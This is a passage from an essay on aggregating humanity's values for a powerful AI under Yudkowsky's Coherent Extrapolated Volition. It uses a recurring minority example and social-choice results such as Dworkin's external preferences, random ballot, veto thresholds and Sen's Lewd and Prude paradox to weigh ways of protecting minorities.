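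### Giving up control that one could keep

Whoever builds the first such machine can refuse equal weights, because nobody else can force them to accept. Yudkowsky thought the builders should give up control anyway. He compared their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by taking advantage of the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. He believed a determined altruist could always find a way to cooperate.

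Yudkowsky also had an argument for people who aren't altruists. Dennis thinks he should own the world, but he can't expect a programmer to agree, and you can't expect the programmer to give the world to you either. Yudkowsky would delete your name from any advice before reading it, so you would have to recommend a general policy. If you couldn't put yourself in Dennis's place, you would want the programmer to ignore people like him. Arbital makes a similar point about building support. As long as nobody knows what the machine will decide, Alice can't easily persuade Carol to use Alice's extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. Carol would have to believe that Alice's was more likely than Bob's to agree with her own, and then they might as well count everyone.

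Both arguments work on people who need someone else's approval, so a programmer who needed nobody's help could ignore them. Yudkowsky's remaining argument relies on the fear of making one's own mistakes permanent, and he didn't claim it would persuade everybody. He didn't know whether other projects would have anything to fight over, leaving aside those run by people like Dennis or by people too careless to doubt themselves.

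He also kept some control for the builders. They can shut the machine down until they finally release it, but they must not adjust what it does once it is running: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they didn't like the first result, he would let them try about three different designs. He measured the influence this gave them over the future as about 1.6 bits, the information conveyed by choosing among three options. He thought choosing among sixteen would be too much like rigging the outcome.

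The builders' restraint protects people from the builders, but it could leave a minority badly exposed to the majority. Yudkowsky accepted as a real possibility that if 80% of humanity agreed with each other and 20% didn't, the 80% might vote to take the vote away from the 20%, or make sure the 20% grew up to think as they did. He thought trying to rule this out in advance was dangerous, because programmers who made sure that CEV gave the right answer would no longer be letting humanity decide.

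### Doing nothing

A machine that does nothing when it finds people in hopeless disagreement can benefit the stronger side, even though inaction sounds neutral. Suppose a majority wants to kill a minority, and the machine stands aside because the two groups' volitions don't agree. The majority gets what it wants if the minority can't defend itself, but the minority survives if it has a strong army.

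Ordinary politics also favours the status quo. Gilens and Page found that even policy changes wanted by about 80% of the American public happened only about 43% of the time. Inaction would leave Ruth's animals as they are, but it would save her from the hostile option, H, unless someone was already hurting her.

Shutting the machine down is also a decision of this kind. Yudkowsky wrote that the builders could always say no before the machine started and leave humanity no worse off than before. This is true only if "before" means the moment just before they would have started it. In the same essay, he expected that careless people would otherwise build a machine that destroyed everyone, so the builders' refusal might let the next project decide. If Dennis ran that project, the builders would end up living under his values after refusing to impose their own.

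### Enforcement without cost

In most conflicts, the losers can make victory worth less to the winners. Suppose Ruth's ten would revolt if the ninety imposed A, and the revolt would have a 10% chance of wrecking the world, leaving it worth 0 to everybody. If the revolt did no other damage, imposing A would be worth 0.9 to each of the ninety. They would do better to offer the compromise, C, which is worth 0.95 to them. The same is true for any chance of disaster above 5%. Ruth would lose little by revolting, because A is worth no more to her than a wrecked world.

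A risk of about 1% would be enough to protect her from H, since the ninety barely prefer H to A. This works only if the ten could do serious damage and the ninety believe they would. Ten ordinary people out of a hundred might manage neither, but ten who controlled the water supply could probably manage both.

Now suppose a machine can put down any revolt without risk or effort. The ninety no longer have a reason to offer C, so they choose A, or H if it is available. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg's point about a majority that would barely bother to persecute anyone depends on this change.

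The change would affect minority rulers as well. South Africa's apartheid government needed white conscripts to keep order and black workers to run the mines and factories. If a machine had done both jobs at no cost, strikes would have achieved nothing and the government could have lasted as long as its supporters wanted. If the machine had instead enforced an equal vote for every South African, no white army could have stopped it. A powerful enforcer can therefore take away the power of a large group or of a small armed one, depending on whom it obeys.

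People probably wouldn't all lose the power to resist at once. If a machine still depended on people to run its power stations and make its chips, those people would keep some ability to strike, even if everyone else had lost theirs. They could use that power to demand a say for everybody, or just for themselves.

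## Limits on what a majority may decide

If a machine can carry out any decision without effort, Ruth's ten can't protect themselves by fighting or striking. The people who design the procedure would have to protect them by limiting what a majority may decide. Constitutions already do this when they leave matters to regions or individuals, require more than a bare majority, or list rights.

### Giving each group its own share

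One option is to divide the world and let each group run its part by its own values. Suppose the ten get a tenth of all land and the ninety get the rest. If the ten only wanted to live under dark skies or practise an unpopular religion, they would be as well off as if they had won a vote, even though they would still be a minority.

In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips, which they store in their own garages and warehouses. In a liberal society, this is none of their neighbours' business, even if the neighbours think it is a waste. Carlsmith calls the wish to stop such people a "meddling preference", because it concerns what they do in a space that is properly theirs.

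Ruth's wish covers every forest, including those on other people's land. If her utility depends on how much of the land is free of suffering animals, a tenth of it is worth 0.1 to her, and the rest is worth 0.9 to the ninety. Both sides would prefer applying the compromise, C, everywhere, which is worth 0.4 to her and 0.95 to them. Dividing the land works better when the two sides value different places. If one tenth of the land held three tenths of the animals, and the ninety cared only about area, Ruth could take that tenth and get 0.3 while the ninety still got 0.9. But if she couldn't accept any animal suffering anywhere, no share short of the whole would be worth anything to her.

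Carlsmith thinks there are limits on what people may do in their own space. They may not torture a child at home, and he would extend this to digital minds on a home computer. Ruth could argue that the ninety's forests are full of similar suffering. The ninety could answer that nobody is inflicting it on the animals, and that a forest isn't a torture chamber. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their own territory, but he doesn't try to settle the question. The designers would have to answer much the same question that Ruth and her neighbours disagree about before they could decide whether she is meddling.

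Division also creates new minorities. A child born in Ruth's tenth might grow up to love wild forests, and a child born among the ninety might grow up to agree with Ruth. They could move if both territories let people leave and enter, but a group that is allowed to run its share entirely by its own values could refuse to allow this.

### Leaving out wishes about other people

If division fails because people care about each other's lives, the designers could stop counting wishes about other people's lives. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what you get yourself, from external preferences, about what other people get. He thought that counting external preferences gives some people more than their equal share of influence.

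One of Dworkin's examples is a town that can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim and 45 want to see plays. Another 15 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes or think plays are immoral. If everyone counts, the pool wins by 55 to 45. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 45 to 40. Dworkin would say that the 15 have made the swimmers' enjoyment count for more than the playgoers'. This matters most when prejudice is involved, since people then lose partly because others think they deserve less.

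H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that this isn't double counting. The 15 have one vote each, like everybody else, and ignoring them means counting them zero times.

Dworkin didn't expect voters to separate personal preferences from external ones, partly because the two mix. A white student who wants white classmates has a personal preference, but it depends on an external one. He saw rights as a practical remedy because they can take a decision away from the majority when that decision is likely to reflect what people think of each other. A machine that could work out everyone's volition might separate the two kinds of preference directly, much as Kosoy's first round of bargaining tries to do.

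The filter would protect Ruth from a majority that wanted the hostile option, H, because it would hurt her. It would also remove most of her influence over the forests, since her wishes for animals concern lives other than her own. Suppose 30 of the 90 like walking in wild forests, and the other 60 are glad that the forests exist. If the filter also excludes wishes about animals and distant places, only the 30 walkers' preferences count, and A wins by 30 to 0.

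Many moral convictions are external preferences in this sense. White abolitionists, for example, wanted freedom for other people. A procedure that counted the enslaved people could leave out the abolitionists' wishes with little damage, because the enslaved people would have had strong personal preferences against slavery. But CEV doesn't extrapolate Ruth's animals, so they have nobody else to speak for them. Filtering out external preferences therefore makes the choice of whom to count much more important.

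A defender of Dworkin could reply that Ruth is still free to argue that animals have rights. On this view, people should judge her conviction on its merits, as a claim about justice, and it shouldn't gain weight just because she wants it to be true. That is reasonable in a society with courts and public debate, but nobody would hear her argument in a procedure that only combines preferences.

### Drawing a ballot

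Another way to limit the majority is random ballot, which gives every group a chance proportional to its size by drawing one ballot from a hat. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. Each of Ruth's ten gets their proportional share, an expected value of 0.1.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong studied guarantees of this sort in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (working paper 2003, journal version 2005). In their model, people either like or dislike each outcome, and the procedure returns a mixture of outcomes, which can be a lottery, a way of sharing time or a way of dividing a budget. A person's utility is the total share of the mixture that goes to outcomes they like.

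Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, describe two guarantees from that work. Individual fair share means that each of n people likes the result at least 1/n of the time. Unanimous fair share extends this to groups, so if 10% of people have identical preferences, they must like the result at least 10% of the time. The paper compares several rules, which treat Ruth very differently. Suppose only A and B are available, the ninety like only A, and Ruth's group likes only B:

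| Rule | Chance of B, with ten in Ruth's group | Chance of B, if Ruth is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pick whatever most people like | 0 | 0 |
| Random ballot | 10% | 1% |
| Maximise the product of utilities (Nash) | 10% | 1% |
| Make the worst-off person as well off as possible (egalitarian) | 50% | 50% |

The egalitarian rule protects Ruth best, but it treats ninety people who agree as if they were one person. Random ballot and the Nash rule give a larger group more influence without letting it take everything.

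Bogomolnaia and colleagues found that no rule can meet individual fair share, never give anyone a reason to lie, and always be efficient, which means that no other mixture would help someone without hurting anyone. The egalitarian rule fails because people can gain by lying. Suppose Ann can come to a club on Monday or Tuesday, Ben only on Tuesday, and Cat only on Wednesday. Under the rule, half the meetings are on Tuesday and half on Wednesday, so each person can attend half of them. If Ann claims that she can only come on Monday, each day gets a third of the meetings, and she can attend the two thirds held on Monday and Tuesday.

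The club can stop this by turning Ann away on Tuesdays, since she said she couldn't come. Aziz and colleagues show that the egalitarian rule then gives nobody a reason to lie. But nobody can exclude Ruth from the future of wild animals, because she lives in the same world as everyone else, whatever she claimed to like.

Random ballot can be inefficient. In the running example, both sides would prefer C to a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. Aziz and colleagues discuss a variant, the conditional utilitarian rule, that sometimes selects such compromises. Each person still controls an equal share of the probability, but their share goes to the outcome with the most support from others among those they like. If the ninety say they like A and C, and the ten say they like B and C, everybody's share goes to C and Ruth gets 0.4.

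This rule gives nobody a reason to lie as long as people simply like or dislike each outcome. But the ninety like A slightly more than C. If eleven of them claim to dislike C, C's support falls to 89, below A's 90. All ninety then give their shares to A, the ten still give theirs to C, and Ruth ends up with 0.04. If her group responds by claiming to like only B, it gets back to 0.1.

The group guarantee also protects only people with identical preferences. If five of the ten wanted to end predation and the other five only wanted to cure diseases, and neither half liked the other's future, each half would be guaranteed only 5%. Duddy's *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* argues that the original fairness criterion permits unfair rules, and instead proposes guaranteeing every subgroup, such as a class or an ethnic group, a fair chance that at least one of its members will like the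 result.

None of these guarantees limits how bad the rest of the mixture can be. With H available, random ballot still gives Ruth's group its 10% chance of B, but the other 90% is now a chance of H. Aziz and colleagues recommend mixtures for frequent decisions with low stakes, such as scheduling a club or funding local projects. In those cases, a proportional share gives everybody something. But if the procedure draws one ballot for the whole future, Ruth has a 90% chance of getting nothing.

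### Making it easier to block than to act

A procedure can also protect a minority by letting it block outcomes. The rules Yudkowsky first proposed for CEV made blocking easier than acting, and the difference was larger for more specific futures. Under such rules, a small group could probably block H but not bring about B.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose how much agreement to require. As the required majority grows, other people are less likely to impose a decision on you, and if everyone has to agree, they can't. But reaching agreement gets harder, because each person can hold out for a better deal. A person who doesn't yet know which side they will be on should want the rule that minimizes the combined harm from imposed decisions and from the difficulty of reaching agreement.

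As an invented example, suppose a decision needs a fraction k of the votes. Each person loses 50k² in reaching it, and the expected loss from being overruled is 60(1 − k) on an ordinary question and 90(1 − k) on a serious one.

| Votes needed | Total cost, ordinary question | Total cost, grave question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 60% | 42 | 54 |
| 90% | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 |

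The best threshold is 60% of the votes for the ordinary question and 90% for the grave one. The calculation gives no special reason to choose 50%. Choosing the values of a powerful machine is one of the gravest questions, so the argument seems to support a very high threshold for it.

The weakness of requiring unanimity is that people also suffer when nothing changes. The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined passengers in a railway compartment not labelled as smoking or non-smoking. A unanimity rule lets one smoker fill the compartment with smoke if smoking is allowed until everyone agrees to ban it, but lets one objector keep the air clean if smoking is forbidden until everyone agrees to allow it.

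Suppose any ten of the hundred people can block a change. The forests are wild today, so Ruth's group of ten can stop H, but the other ninety can stop both B and C. Ruth gets A, worth 0. Now suppose an earlier generation had already ended the suffering of wild animals, along with most of wild nature. The same veto would let the ten keep B, worth 1. The result differs because the vote starts from a different state of the world, even though her group has the same size and the same power to block.

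A veto therefore suits a minority that wants to be left alone. It also greatly helps any group that already has what it wants, but does little for a minority that wants change. When the group is very small and the decision very large, a veto can also block every option, as in Cederborg's example of a fanatic and a heretic, where no AI can benefit both.

### Lewd and Prude

Rights let each person decide certain questions, however many people disagree. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that even a very small set of rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

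His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks that is less dangerous, as a book passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings:

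| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself:

1. Lewd has the last word between reading it and leaving it unread. He wants to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Prude has the last word between reading it and leaving it unread. He doesn't want to read it, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
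3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The ranking is circular, so every possible outcome either overrides someone's right or leaves both men preferring a different outcome.

The conflict can also arise with more than three outcomes. Suppose one person decides between w and x, and another between y and z. The first ranks the options z, w, x, y, from best to worst, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. The first person's right puts w above x, and both people prefer x to y. The second person's right puts y above z, and both prefer z to w, so the ranking is circular. Sen proved that no procedure can accept every possible set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and let at least two people each decide between one pair of options. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of slides named after Sen's paper,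 states a version in which each person's right works in only one direction. For example, Lewd could insist on reading the book but not on leaving it unread.

Serious moral views can lead to the same result as the slightly silly example of Lewd and Prude. Suppose Ruth owns a small ancient wood, her neighbour owns a large plantation, and the only team of vets can treat the animals in just one of them. Ruth would most like the vets to treat the plantation, which has more animals, then her own wood, then neither. Her neighbour would most like them to treat neither, then the plantation, then the wood, because he values the ancient wood more. If each owner has the last word on their own land, treating Ruth's wood ranks above treating neither, and treating neither ranks above treating the plantation. But both owners prefer treating the plantation to treating Ruth's wood.

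They could solve this by agreeing that Ruth leaves her wood alone and he lets the vets into his plantation. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard described a similar solution, in which people give up a right when using it would backfire. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, the outcome Prude likes least. So Prude gives up his right and reads the book.

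This is easier to accept for the woods than for the book. Someone would have to make Prude keep reading, which is an odd thing for a liberal society to enforce. Sen instead blamed the Pareto principle. He thought a preference everyone shares shouldn't always decide the matter if it is about other people's private lives. The solution also depends on what people own. Ruth gets her favourite outcome because her neighbour cares about her wood, and without it she would have nothing to offer him.

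We could also assume that people won't have such preferences, but this looks unsafe to anyone who wants protection that doesn't depend on other people's goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly holds, roughly, that you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will, whether or not they use it. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* shows that this kind of freedom also leads to a version of Sen's paradox, and that limiting which preferences people may have doesn't easily avoid it.

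### A say over what the machine wants for you

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that a very capable AI must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences it adopts about that person if it is to be safe, though this alone would not be enough. Ordinary people would then have a say before the AI sets its goals for them.

He argues that no AI can meet this condition and also simply do what a group wants. In his example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who likes doing so. Everyone else wants just as strongly for him to stop being that kind of person, and the AI can change him without side effects. Nobody cares about autonomy as a principle, and everyone, including Dave, agrees that the group's will is to stop the knuckle cracking. An AI that gives Dave meaningful influence over what it wants for him must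 leave him alone, so it cannot also do what the group wants.

Real people care about autonomy, so they might choose rules that left Dave alone, just as they already have laws about property and privacy. Cederborg's example shows that this protection would depend on what the group happened to want. It wouldn't help someone whose neighbours valued autonomy in general but made an exception for people like him.

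Cederborg also compares people to cells. If Gregg wants to move his mind onto a computer and let his body die, an AI that understands him correctly and helps him will kill all his cells. Likewise, doing what a group wants can be bad for every person in it. The comparison is a useful warning, but it exaggerates the gap between a group and its members, because people, unlike cells, have wishes that help determine what the group wants.

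It is less clear how much influence is meaningful. If Dave counted for more than other people on questions about himself, he would need the weight of more than 99 people to outvote the rest of a group of a hundred, and of about eight billion to outvote the rest of the world. In a large enough population, only something close to a veto would protect him. But if everybody has a veto over the machine's goals for them, Sen's problem returns. Lewd and Prude both prefer Prude reading the book to the likely alternative, yet the machine would need Prude's permission to pursue that outcome. Since Prude could give it, as in Gibbard's solution, the conflict need not rule out a veto.

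Ruth would be safe from neighbours who wanted the machine to hurt her. Cederborg points out that a hostile AI can hurt unselfish people through whatever they care about, so she should also have a say if somebody wanted to spread wildlife just to distress her. If they wanted to spread it because they loved wildlife, she would have no special influence over that wish, because it would not be about her.

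### Why Yudkowsky refused to write in rights

Yudkowsky could have protected people by starting from their individual volitions, but he thought nobody could undo that choice. He also doubted that the programmers could define an individual.

Yudkowsky's hardest example was infants. A six-month-old's mind doesn't contain a plan to become an adult, so if the machine extrapolated only that mind, the child might develop into something very strange. The parents' wishes would have no influence unless the infant's own volition included them. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise not want what others would call a rescue. Yudkowsky asked whether his critics were sure they didn't want a "tyranny of the 95% majority" in such cases. He accepted that a later civilisation might disagree with him and let the infants develop in their own way.

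Christian Rovner, a reader, told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with letting a majority decide everything. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner wanted an inalienable right, and that the machine could learn about such a right only from people who believed in it. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner replied that he wanted it to have power only over the minority. Yudkowsky thought this still meant choosing individualism for everyone else.

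He had once been a strict libertarian, opposed to even the smallest effect on a person without their consent, but he had become less sure. He accepted that he might be in the overruled 5%, and that if libertarianism was correct, his design was wrong. He guessed that humanity would write a bill of rights into whatever replaced CEV. He wouldn't write it in himself, because he expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

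That is a good reason to keep the list of rights short. If each right independently has a 70% chance of being correct, the chance that ten are all correct is less than 3%. A wrong entry also does less damage if people can amend it later. The list could start with one right, such as protection from deliberate harm by a machine, and let each person waive it. Yudkowsky's worry about permanent mistakes applies much less to a right like this, though the programmers would still have to choose it and define harm.

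His argument that a collective start leaves more options open is also stronger for humanity as a whole than for a minority. If 80% of people vote to exclude the other 20%, only the 80% can later reverse that decision.

Yudkowsky's remaining safeguard was a Last Judge, a person who could look at the result before the machine acted and say only yes or no. This would protect Ruth if the judge found her fate appalling, but she would then depend on the judge's values much as she would otherwise depend on the majority's.

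### The sponsors' vote

In the "selfish bastards" case, Arbital gives this yes-or-no power to the project's sponsors, so that they can stop the other 90% of humanity from keeping artificial people as slaves. The artificial people have no vote, since they don't exist yet. Bargaining between delegates wouldn't protect them, because the case assumes the 90% want slaves badly enough to outweigh the minority's objections.

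Arbital argues that the usual reasons for sharing control then fail. Fairness to the 90% must be weighed against fairness to the people they would hurt. The sponsors wouldn't be betraying supporters, because the 90% did nothing to support the project. And the sponsors can't defer to everyone's extrapolated judgement as wiser than their own, because that judgement horrifies them.

Each sponsor's weight in the vote depends on their contribution, which might mean what they achieved or what anyone could reasonably have expected them to achieve. Under Arbital's proposal, the sponsors can't edit the plan. They must judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without considering whether refusing it would get them something better. The machine also extrapolates everyone else as if they didn't know about the vote, so those people can't adjust their wishes to get past it.

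If the sponsors say no, the second extrapolation leaves out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. Arbital argues that it would be hard for those people to complain about the sponsors ignoring them if they believe the powerful may ignore everyone else.

We can see whom the vote protects by keeping Ruth's group at ten and changing who paid. Suppose twelve of the hundred are sponsors, each contributed the same amount, and they decide by majority vote.

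If seven of the sponsors belong to Ruth's group, they can reject H. The second extrapolation would then probably drop the ill will behind H and return A. They could reject A too, if they thought endless suffering in the forests was too horrible to allow, but doing so would shut the machine down and leave the forests as they are. Arbital's rules also stop them from threatening a refusal in order to get C, so Ruth's group can use the vote to protect itself but not to help the animals.

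If all twelve sponsors belong to the ninety, the ten have no vote. Sponsors who agreed with the other 78 would approve H, so the ten are safe from it only if the sponsors are more troubled by it than the other 78 are. Weighting votes by contribution could also leave Ruth with no protection, even if her sponsors were in the majority, if one of the other sponsors had paid most of the cost.

The vote therefore goes to those who supplied money or work, and it protects a minority only when the minority or its sympathisers were among them. In Arbital's case, it protects artificial people who have no power, because the sponsors happen to care about them. Since the sponsors can only vote yes or no, selfish sponsors can't simply take the future for themselves. But they could still approve a plan that hurt other people, who would have no vote.
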